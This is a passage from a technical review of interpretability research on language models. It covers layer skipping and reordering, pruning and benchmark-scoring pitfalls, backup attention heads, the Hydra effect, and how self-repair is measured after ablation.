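
- skip the middle layers;
- run them in reverse order;
- run them in a random order, averaged over ten shuffles;
- run them all on the same input and average the results;
- do that three times, feeding each average back in;
- run the centre layer over and over, as many times as there were middle layers.

Copying the centre layer lowered scores by far the most, and they quickly fell to the level of guessing. With the other variants, scores fell gradually as more layers were affected, except that running layers in parallel greatly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Running layers in reversed or random order worked better than skipping them, so layers still contribute something useful even in the wrong place. Llama2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters tolerated skipping about as well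 as Llama2-7B when the same proportion of layers was missing. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. If each layer used its own format, reordering the layers should have ruined performance, and if they all did the same thing, replacing them with copies of one layer should have worked. They also found that the residual streams after different middle layers point in similar directions. This is weak evidence on its own, because each stream is the previous one plus a small update and would look similar in any case. Sun and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the similar layers are also the ones that tolerate rearrangement.

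### What averaging and copying do to the size of the updates

These variants differ both in which layers they run and in how much they add to the stream. Suppose M middle layers receive the stream x, layer i adds f_i(x), and S is the sum of these updates. In the parallel variant, each layer returns x + f_i(x), and averaging the M results gives x + S/M. With twelve layers, the stream therefore receives a twelfth of S. The derivation for ResNets concerned a different parallel variant, which summed the updates and so kept all of S.

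The table gives each variant's total update and its approximate rank in Sun and colleagues' overall comparison. The totals ignore the smaller effects of layers on one another, and f_c is the update of the centre layer.

| What runs in place of the M middle layers | Approximate update | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| All in parallel, averaged, three rounds | 3S/M | 1 |
| Each once, in random order | S | 2 |
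| Each once, in reverse order | S | 3 |
| All in parallel, averaged, one round | S/M | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| M copies of the centre layer | M·f_c | 6 |

The size of each intervention explains much of this ranking. Reversed order keeps all of S while the parallel variant keeps only a fraction, which would explain why the parallel variant did worse, a result Sun and colleagues found curious. Random order should do better than reversed order because a random shuffle changes the relative order of about half the pairs of layers, while a reversal changes all of them.

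Looping the parallel layers was meant to test whether some layers contribute only once their input contains the right information from other layers. Looping did help, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. But averaging would also produce this pattern. Averaging the outputs of M layers divides their sum by M, so it takes about M rounds to add the full sum. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would show how much of the benefit comes from the size of the update.

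The top of the ranking is harder to explain this way. With more than three layers, three averaged rounds add less to the stream than running the layers in a random order does, yet they scored higher. Looping may recover some of the computation that depends on order, because after the first round each layer can respond to the outputs of all the others. The smaller update may also keep the stream closer to its normal range.

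The size of the updates is another possible explanation for why replacing layers with copies of a single layer fails. Suppose sixteen layers each add an update of length 1, and the updates are perpendicular to one another, which is close to what Liu and colleagues observed for neighbouring layers in language models. The sum of the updates has length √16, or 4, so skipping all sixteen layers leaves the residual stream 4 units from its normal value. Sixteen copies of one update have a total length of 16 and leave the stream about 15.5 units from that value. Copying would therefore do far more damage than skipping even if the layers were interchangeable members of an ensemble, each with its own errors.

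When Sun and colleagues replaced a few middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the centre layer, the hidden states became less similar to one another and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Skipping the same layers left the pattern of similarities between hidden states much as it was in the full model. Their explanation is that repeating a layer pushes the hidden states out of the representation space that the layers share. Jastrzębski and colleagues had earlier run into the same problem when they repeated the last block of a ResNet, and had to scale down its output.

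The copying result counts against the simplest form of refinement, in which every middle layer takes the same step towards a target. Repeating such a step would be safe, because the step would shrink as the residual stream approached the target. The result is much weaker evidence that each layer performs a distinct function. A fairer test of this would scale the copies so that their total update had its normal size, or replace only one layer with its neighbour.

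### How far later layers depend on earlier ones

Survival shows only that the final output stayed close to the original. Csordás and colleagues looked inside the altered run to see how the remaining layers reacted. They skipped layer s in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, and recorded how the update of each later layer l changed:

dependence of l on s = ‖u_l − u′_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

Here u_l is the vector that layer l adds in the normal run, u′_l is the vector it adds when layer s is skipped, and the bars denote vector length. If layer 50 normally adds a vector of length 2, and skipping layer 10 changes it by a vector of length 1, the dependence is 0.5. For each pair of layers, the researchers took the largest value over all tokens in ten maths problems, because a layer may be needed only occasionally.

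Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers computed considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed it very little. The late layers were still about as important for the final prediction as the early ones, so they conclude that the late layers do important but largely independent work.

Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect at later tokens. Attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones, so this shows whether the model reuses a layer's results. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. The logit lens predictions began to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth. These results suggest that the second half of the model mostly adjusts the prediction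 for the current token.

The independent-votes reading of residual networks fits this second half better than the reading in which layers correct one another, because later layers' updates would have changed if they were repairing the damage from a missing layer. In the first half, later layers' updates do change a lot, but the measure doesn't capture the direction of the change, so it can't distinguish repair from disruption. Because of this difference between the halves, two layers may both look dispensable in a deletion test even though the rest of the network depends on one far more than the other. The scores are also maxima, so a layer that matters a great deal at one token and hardly anywhere else would score high and still look dispensable in a test that averages over a million tokens.

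The size of the updates could again be part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues found that updates become much smaller, relative to the stream, around the middle of the network and grow again only in the last few layers. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so removing a relatively small update barely changes what later layers receive. The late layers may therefore depend little on one another because they don't use one another's results, or only because each result is a small part of their input. Replacing an update with an unrelated one of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

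They also removed one layer's contribution from the input of only one later layer. This revealed scattered pairs of strongly linked layers, some of them far apart. Swapping neighbours can't test links between distant layers, because layers 10 and 40 still run in the right order when layers 10 and 11 change places. So a model can still work after any swap of neighbouring middle layers and yet depend heavily on the order of its layers. Larger shuffles can disrupt distant links, which may be one reason that shuffling more layers does more damage.

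Csordás and colleagues found that extra layers do not seem to add new kinds of steps to a model's computation. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of an independently trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. They also found no sign that models use their later layers more for harder maths problems or for questions that require more facts in sequence. If extra layers mostly divide the work into smaller steps, deleting one layer should harm a deeper model less.

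### When a rearrangement corrects an error

A rearranged model can also do better than the original. Ng reported in a 2026 blog post that running a block of neighbouring layers twice raised accuracy. Prompted by that report, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried repeating and, separately, removing every possible block in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B (*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*). Performance collapsed when they repeated or removed blocks that crossed layer 6. Removing blocks past layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from six subjects. However, a 36-layer model has 666 blocks of neighbouring layers, and the best of 666 attempts will probably look good partly by luck, so the gain needs checking on new questions.

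Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for a separate arrangement of layers for each maths question. They call an arrangement a program, and count it as valid for a question if the model then answers correctly. The search checked each answer against the known solution and concentrated on the more promising changes. On the easiest of five levels, the standard run of Qwen3-8B answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly. The search found a valid program for 67.1 percent when it could only skip layers, 70.3 percent when it could only repeat them, and 92.4 percent when it could do both. On the hardest level, the standard run answered 8.6 percent correctly, and the search found a valid program for 44.2 percent when it could do both.

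The search checks each attempt against the right answer, so these percentages don't measure the accuracy of a usable model. Many attempts can also produce a high score even if each one seldom works. Westerhoff and colleagues, who reproduced the main search results with six models, found that a fixed set of 100 programs contained a valid one for 72 percent of questions on average, while the standard run solved 28 percent. If the programs succeeded independently, each would need to fix only about 1 percent of the questions that the standard run got wrong to produce that result. Sampling is a fairer comparison, since a model that picks its words with some randomness also gets several chances. With five attempts each, the best programs solved 43 percent of questions and random sampling solved 37 percent, a far smaller advantage than the search results suggest.

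The same caution applies to shorter programs. Li and colleagues found a shorter valid program for 71.9 percent of the questions that the models already answered correctly. A deletion test removes a layer chosen in advance and checks whether the model still works, whereas this search could try many shortened versions until one gave the right answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model works without any given layer.

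Li and colleagues also report that harder questions need more repetition and skipping. Some of that increase is automatic, because the standard run solves fewer hard questions. The scores above imply that, for Qwen3-8B, about 54 percent of the solved questions on the easiest level needed some change to the standard run, compared with about 81 percent on the hardest. The finding doesn't conflict with what Csordás and colleagues saw, because they measured how a model normally uses its layers, and a model may benefit from extra steps that it doesn't normally take.

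To make the method usable, Li and colleagues trained a small network, a router, to choose a program from the question alone. They report that, for every model they tested, the router's first choice gave the right answer more often than ordinary sampling did. Westerhoff and colleagues traced the gains they could reproduce to the format of the answers. The original prompt sometimes led models to present answers in a form that the scoring did not accept, and some programs happened to correct this. Applying a single program to every question corrected it better than the router did. With a prompt that prevented the problem, the router's first choice was the standard layer order for every model. One fixed program still raised Qwen3-32B's score on the fourth level from 16.6 to 33.5 percent, but mainly because it made the model answer within the 50-token limit.

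For many individual errors, some program of skipped and repeated layers produces the right answer. Suppose a block adds a small update f(x). Skipping it adds nothing, and running it twice adds f(x) + f(x + f(x)), or roughly 2f(x). So a program roughly multiplies each block's usual update by 0, 1 or 2. If the right answer was already close behind the wrong one, changing a few of these multipliers may be enough to put it in front. Westerhoff and colleagues found that wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as unrelated ones. In programs that made several changes, undoing one of them brought the error back in 45 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. Both results fit small adjustments to a close decision better than a new line of reasoning.

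Researchers could test this with a control that runs the block once and doubles its output. If that corrected the same answers, the benefit would come from giving the block more weight. If only running the block twice corrected them, the block would be using its own earlier result, which would be much better evidence of refinement.

If altering a model's layers turns a wrong answer into a right one, those layers had been affecting the answer. If the alteration was to skip a block, that block's contribution had favoured the wrong answer. Accuracy over a whole test can hide these effects, because a model can keep the same score after an intervention while giving different answers. Westerhoff and colleagues found no single change that clearly beat the standard layer order overall, except in the special case of Qwen3-32B, but different changes solved different questions.

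## Does an unchanged test score show that nothing was lost?

Engineers make language models smaller and faster by pruning layers, and they usually judge the result by its scores on standard benchmarks. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used pruning to study where a model stores its knowledge. They reasoned that if a model can still answer factual questions after losing a layer, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the answers. Some models lost about half their layers before their scores collapsed.

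### Removing a block of deep layers

To choose which n layers to remove, Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the residual stream entering and leaving each block of n neighbouring layers, averaged over 10,000 samples of web text. They deleted the block with the smallest angle. This block was usually deep in the network but rarely included the final layer, which changes the stream a lot. As with ResNets, the small updates are enough reason to expect that such a block will be easy to remove.

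MMLU is a set of four-option questions that test general knowledge and problem solving. As more layers were removed from seven models that began with 32 to 80 layers, their MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to about 25 percent, the score for guessing. The drop came after the loss of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

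Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may fail to make good use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may play a critical role in storing knowledge. If the first is right, the model lost little when the deeper layers were removed, but under the second, those layers could still do important work that MMLU doesn't test. Either would produce a flat MMLU score, so we can't use the score to tell which is right.

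### Before and after repair

Those thresholds come from models that Gromov and colleagues "healed" after pruning by fine-tuning them on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Only the results without this fine-tuning are evidence about the original computation.

| Layers removed | Measure | Without repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with the smallest angle | MMLU accuracy | Flat, then a sudden drop | Flat for slightly longer |
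| Block with the smallest angle | Loss on web text | Reaches the level of guessing at about the same point | Rises slowly and steadily |
| Deepest layers except the last | MMLU accuracy | Falls quickly towards guessing | Close to the result for the smallest-angle block |
| Deepest layers except the last | Loss on web text | Rises fast even after small removals | Almost the same as for the smallest-angle block |

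The flat MMLU score in the first row reflects the original network, since repair improved it only modestly. The results in the last two rows, from Llama-2-70B, depend on the repair. Gromov and colleagues take the success of simply dropping the deepest layers as evidence that models may not use those layers properly. But the model fails without fine-tuning after the layers are dropped, so the original network did depend on them, although activation shift may account for part of the failure.

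Gromov and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning repairs the join where the block used to be and does not teach the model new knowledge. Removing layers probably does other damage too. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and its score on the maths word problems of GSM8K fell from 79.3 percent to 0.9 percent. They then trained all the remaining weights on worked solutions to other GSM8K problems, and the score peaked at 51.5 percent. If the join had been the only problem, training on such similar problems should have raised the score further, though a much longer run might have done better.

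Repair can also change which layers look dispensable. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models, with and without a repair that replaces the removed layers with a linear map. The best layers to remove were in separate parts of the network without the repair, but formed a single block with it. How well a repaired model performs without a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the original model needed that layer.

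### Choosing an answer and writing one

The usual way to score MMLU is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the four options and count the highest as its answer, without having the model write anything. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.60. After a deletion, it assigns 0.05 to the right answer, 0.02 to each wrong option, and 0.30 to some irrelevant word. This method marks both versions correct, but the altered model would write the irrelevant word if it had to generate an answer.

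Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, measured how much the scoring method matters. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways:

- by the likelihood of each option;
- by the likelihood of the answer as a continuation of the text;
- by letting the model write until it reached a final answer.

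With the two likelihood methods, removing a layer caused a large drop in score only near the start of the network. When the models had to write an answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered the score substantially. The models and benchmark were the same throughout, so a researcher who used only likelihoods would have concluded that many layers were dispensable when they were needed for writing an answer.

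Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long passages, but some of it could come from how the models format their answers. Westerhoff and colleagues found that rearranged models gained points by presenting their answers in a form that the scoring accepted, and a pruned model could lose points by no longer doing so. That would still be a change in behaviour that the likelihood scores don't detect, but it would be much less serious than losing the ability to reason.

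*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares written and multiple-choice answers question by question, starting from questions that the intact model could answer both ways. After pruning, models often failed to write the answer but still chose it from the list. In these cases, some information about the answer must have survived, even though the model no longer ranked the answer above every other possible output.

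A model can keep exactly the same score while getting different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compressed models, including quantized ones, which store their weights less precisely. They found "flips", in which some answers go from right to wrong and a similar number go from wrong to right, leaving accuracy about the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, more than 7 percent of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The most extreme case was a quantized model tested on 198 questions from one MMLU subject. It lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of its results changed.

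Flips don't always mean that the model lost an ability. If a model is close to guessing on a question, almost any disturbance can change its answer, and such changes should go from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The extreme case fits that pattern. Researchers can easily check for flips by comparing the two models' answers to each question.

### Why long answers are more fragile

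Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers, without repair, from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on three writing tasks: maths problems (GSM8K), programming problems (HumanEval+) and summaries of news articles (XSUM). Removing some layers made little difference, such as early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered performance in maths and programming, and the positions of these layers varied between models. Summaries held up well unless the deletion damaged the model's writing in general. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, removing a single layer could lower accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, with large drops at layers 6, 23 and 35. When Sun and colleagues ran middle layers in parallel, performance fell most on GSM8K.

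One reason for this fragility is that errors compound. Suppose a deletion gives each token a probability ε of containing an error from which the solution can't recover. If these errors are independent, a solution of N tokens survives with probability

(1 − ε)^N

If ε, the chance that the damage ruins the answer at any given token, is 0.1 percent, a one-token answer survives 99.9 percent of the time, a 100-token answer about 90 percent, and a 2,000-token solution about 13.5 percent. The same damage would barely change the score on a multiple-choice test but would make most long maths solutions fail.

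The independence assumption matters. If half the problems never triggered an error and the other half triggered one on 0.2 percent of tokens, the average error rate would be the same, but about 51 percent of 2,000-token solutions would contain no uncorrected errors. The model may also correct some of its mistakes, so ε should count only those it leaves uncorrected. This makes ε different from the share of tokens on which the altered and original models disagree. With 95 percent agreement and independent disagreements, a 100-token answer would match the original throughout less than 1 percent of the time, but many of the differences might be harmless changes of wording.

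Tests on existing text can't detect whether errors compound. When Lad and colleagues measured top-token agreement, the altered model predicted each token of such a text. If it got one wrong, it still read the correct token before predicting the next, whereas a model writing its own answer has to continue from its mistakes.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested much longer answers. They used AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, each of which takes models thousands of tokens to solve. They write in the introduction that Qwen3-8B's performance on AIME24 collapses after one layer is removed, while its MMLU score declines only gradually. Their detailed results better support a large drop after the second layer is removed than a collapse after the first. With up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and averaged over three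 pruning methods, the model still solved about 43 to 48 percent of the problems after losing one layer, but only about 14 to 18 percent after losing two. The introduction's figure uses only one of the three methods, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Many of the failed solutions repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least ten times. With one pruning method, the share of Qwen3-8B's solutions that looped rose from 10 percent to 40 percent after one deletion and to 100 percent after two. A loop is a clear example of an error from which a solution doesn't recover. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the loops but didn't restore the original accuracy, so looping can't explain the whole loss.

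Deleting layers can damage particular skills, and longer answers give a model more occasions to need them. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen2.5-7B and gave it simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are single digits. Its accuracy fell from 96 to 37 percent when it only had to rank the right digit first, and from 80 to 22 percent when it had to write out an answer. Small errors that compound over a long answer can't explain the first drop, because they would have left a one-token score almost unchanged. The same pruned model could supply a missing closing bracket in 40 percent of short pieces of code, down from 85 percent.

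Gromov and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. When they pruned Llama-2-70B, its scores fell immediately on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue. Its MMLU score stayed flat, even when the model had to write out its reasoning first. They inferred that deep layers matter for reasoning and that small errors don't compound over a long answer. But the intact model scored only about 43 percent on MMLU with written reasoning and 69 percent without it. The written reasoning wasn't helping, so errors in it may not have mattered much. The HellaSwag result may not generalize, since Song and colleagues found that removing middle and late layers from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its score on that test.

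### Inputs that the test leaves out

An intervention can also do little harm on the tested inputs but change the model's behaviour on others. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule classifies a string as true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every opening bracket to come before the closing bracket it pairs with.

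All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on unfamiliar strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(". They scored each model by the percentage of these strings it rejected, where 100 percent meant perfect agreement with the nesting rule and 0 percent meant perfect agreement with the counting rule. The scores varied widely between these extremes.

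Next, Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, so that each head weighted all earlier tokens equally instead of giving some more weight than others. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average. The effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. Some models rejected fewer of these strings than before, and others rejected more, which means that the original attention had made those models worse at applying the nesting rule. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. The correlation is low partly because nearly all the effects on familiar strings were close to zero, which also made them almost useless for predicting the effects on unfamiliar strings.

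Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the intervention on familiar data and become unreliable on unfamiliar data. The design of the task allows a simpler explanation, which is that the model switched from the nesting rule to the counting rule. A head with uniform attention takes an average over the string. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, the average is zero exactly when the numbers match, so uniform attention is enough for the counting rule. The two rules agree on all the familiar strings, so a test on those strings could not have detected even a complete switch from nesting to counting.

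Some of the one-layer models had the opposite problem, a mechanism that showed up only on unfamiliar strings. They accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, where it would get half of the false examples wrong. Li and colleagues think the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar data.

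This gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not always appear. The researchers also studied 79 six-layer models that turn English statements into questions. They overwrote the attention of heads that attend to the main auxiliary verb, the word that should move to the front. Accuracy stayed the same on familiar sentences and changed by less than one percentage point on unfamiliar ones. This intervention was milder, because it left the other heads alone. The bracket experiment is best read as showing that a large hidden effect can occur, without estimating how often.

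### What a claim of survival has to specify

A part of a network can matter for some inputs and be unused on others. If a layer helps only with arithmetic, a test on news summaries will correctly show that the model can summarise news without it. That result doesn't support the broader claim that the layer is redundant, which is a prediction about untested inputs. Such predictions can fail badly, as the bracket models show.

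The reply also assumes that researchers know which inputs need the part. Even when the test includes those inputs, an average can hide the damage to them. If a layer is essential for 1 percent of questions, deleting it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. That is less than the standard error of a 70 percent score on a 1,000-question test, which is about 1.4 points. Comparing results question by question would be more sensitive, and testing only the questions that are supposed to need the layer would be better still. Shrestha and colleagues did something like this when they followed up poor GSM8K scores by testing single-digit sums.

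A fair claim of survival should state the measure, the inputs, what the researchers changed, how they chose it, and whether they repaired the model afterwards. It should also say whether the model had to write its answer and at what length, how many individual answers changed, and what score the model would get by guessing. By this standard, the findings of Gromov and colleagues support the claim that Llama-2-70B, without repair, can lose a large block of layers whose input and output are similar and still choose the right option on MMLU about as often as before, even though its GSM8K score starts to fall with the first layers removed. "The deep layers are unnecessary" is far too broad a summary of these findings.

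## Does survival mean that the altered part was not used?

An OR gate, like component C in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Suppose its two inputs, A and B, carry the same signal.

| Removed | A sends | B sends | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network keeps working when either copy, A or B, is removed, but fails when both are removed. Both copies therefore look unused to a researcher who removes one component at a time.

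Failure when both components are removed doesn't prove duplication either. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 logit, and A and B each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Without one of them the lead is 0.4, and without both it is −0.2, so the network answers wrongly only when both are missing. Its pattern of right and wrong answers matches the OR gate's in all four cases, yet neither component duplicates the other. Measuring the lead distinguishes this network from one with duplicates. Here each single removal lowers the lead by 0.6 and the joint removal lowers it by 1.2, whereas with duplicates the single removals barely change the lead and the joint removal lowers it a lot.

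### Overdetermination and preemption

The OR gate is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most ablation experiments rely on this idea, and borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall, of a kind philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither throw.

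In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. The equivalent in a network is a backup component, which contributes little while the main one works and takes over when it is missing. Mueller classes the known cases of backup in language models as preemption. As of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, as in the example with the 1-logit lead, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, simple ablation would find the main component and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly for the loss of the main component, but if it compensates fully, ablation would miss both.

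Components can also look like duplicates because the test inputs are too narrow. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a neuron that predicts country names. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either detector alone might be enough for the prediction. Testing questions with only one kind would show that the two detectors have different functions.

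### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first found backups in a language model while studying a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They worked out how it completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name's, on average.

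They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value on another sentence, but only along chosen routes through the network. This let them measure each head's direct effect on the output for the two names. Three heads, which they called name movers, attended to the right name and copied it to the output. To check whether other heads also copied the name, they replaced each name mover's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, and the right name's lead over the other fell by only 5 percent.

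When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, other heads now had direct effects on the answer. They called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that the backup heads also copy names in the intact model on more general text. The backups start copying on the original task too if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They therefore seem to be ordinary name-copying heads that come later in the network, where the stream normally shows that the name has already been copied.

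Wang and colleagues devised a test for missing backups, using an OR gate as their example. If a model contains two identical circuits joined by OR, a researcher who finds only one of them has an account that performs as well as the whole model. To expose the omission, the test removes the same set of components K from the proposed circuit C and from the full model M, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

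Here F is the average lead of the right name. If K is the whole first circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the researcher's account, while the full model still works through the second circuit. The paper's own circuit had 26 heads, including the backups, and reproduced 87 percent of the model's lead. It stayed close to the full model when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the most damaging K found a gap of 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original lead, so the account was still incomplete.

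### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backups. McGrath and colleagues then found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without any form of dropout. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it may have strengthened it in GPT-2.

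The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. For each attention part and MLP in the model's 32 layers, they measured the direct effect by converting that part's output alone into logits. They measured the total effect by overwriting the output with values from 15 other prompts.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and also anything later layers would have used from it. Later layers were changing their outputs in ways that offset the loss. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit more than usual, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered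 it less. Neither change would have happened if the layers contributed independently, as in the ensemble reading of residual networks.

The two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at middle layers. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance between prompts, but nearly all of the response there came from MLPs that lowered the logit less. The strongest statistical evidence for repair in that part of the network therefore comes from MLPs opposing the logit less, rather than from another component taking over.

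In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, one component supplies x, a later one responds with f, and the output is x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x, so the output is 0 whatever x is. Under self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and takes on that value when x is removed. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though x was producing the output under self-repair and had no net effect on it under erasure.

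### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between what an ablation does to the output and what it does to the ablated head's own contribution:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. In the paper's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

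They measured this for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, using resample ablation, and ran similar experiments on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, so it is not limited to factual prompts or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was partial, since ablating these heads still lowered the logit on average. It was also noisy. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, improving the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating them.

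Some heads in the final layer also showed self-repair, though no later attention part or MLP could respond to their loss. The source is the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Let S be the scale that this step divides by in the normal run, and S′ the scale after the ablation. If nothing else reacts, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

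Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains is amplified. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Under the definition, the 0.19 difference is self-repair. It equals 38 percent of the head's contribution, and it comes entirely from the 2 percent change in scale, since no remaining component has changed its output.

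Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which hides the cases where rescaling made the damage worse. They call the figure directional, and it is best read as evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

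### Counterweights

Apparent repair can also come from a later component that normally cancels part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.3, so that together they contribute 0.2. If a researcher removes the head, the later component has nothing to respond to and contributes 0. The logit falls by 0.2 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, so the formula gives 0.3 of self-repair, although no new component has become active.

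A genuine backup can produce the same score:

| Later component | Writes in the normal run | Writes after the head is removed | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Only the backup can perform part of the head's function. The counterweight reduces the head's net effect in every run, so the head mattered less to the output than its direct effect suggested. Rushing and Nanda had already found counterweight neurons. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair was usually one that had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less.

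Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, claim more broadly that self-repair as a whole is the release of a response that was already active before the ablation. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the task of judging statements true or false. Each statement was paired with another that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

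An ablation shows only the start and end of a change, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on at some threshold from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the core's activation in steps:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

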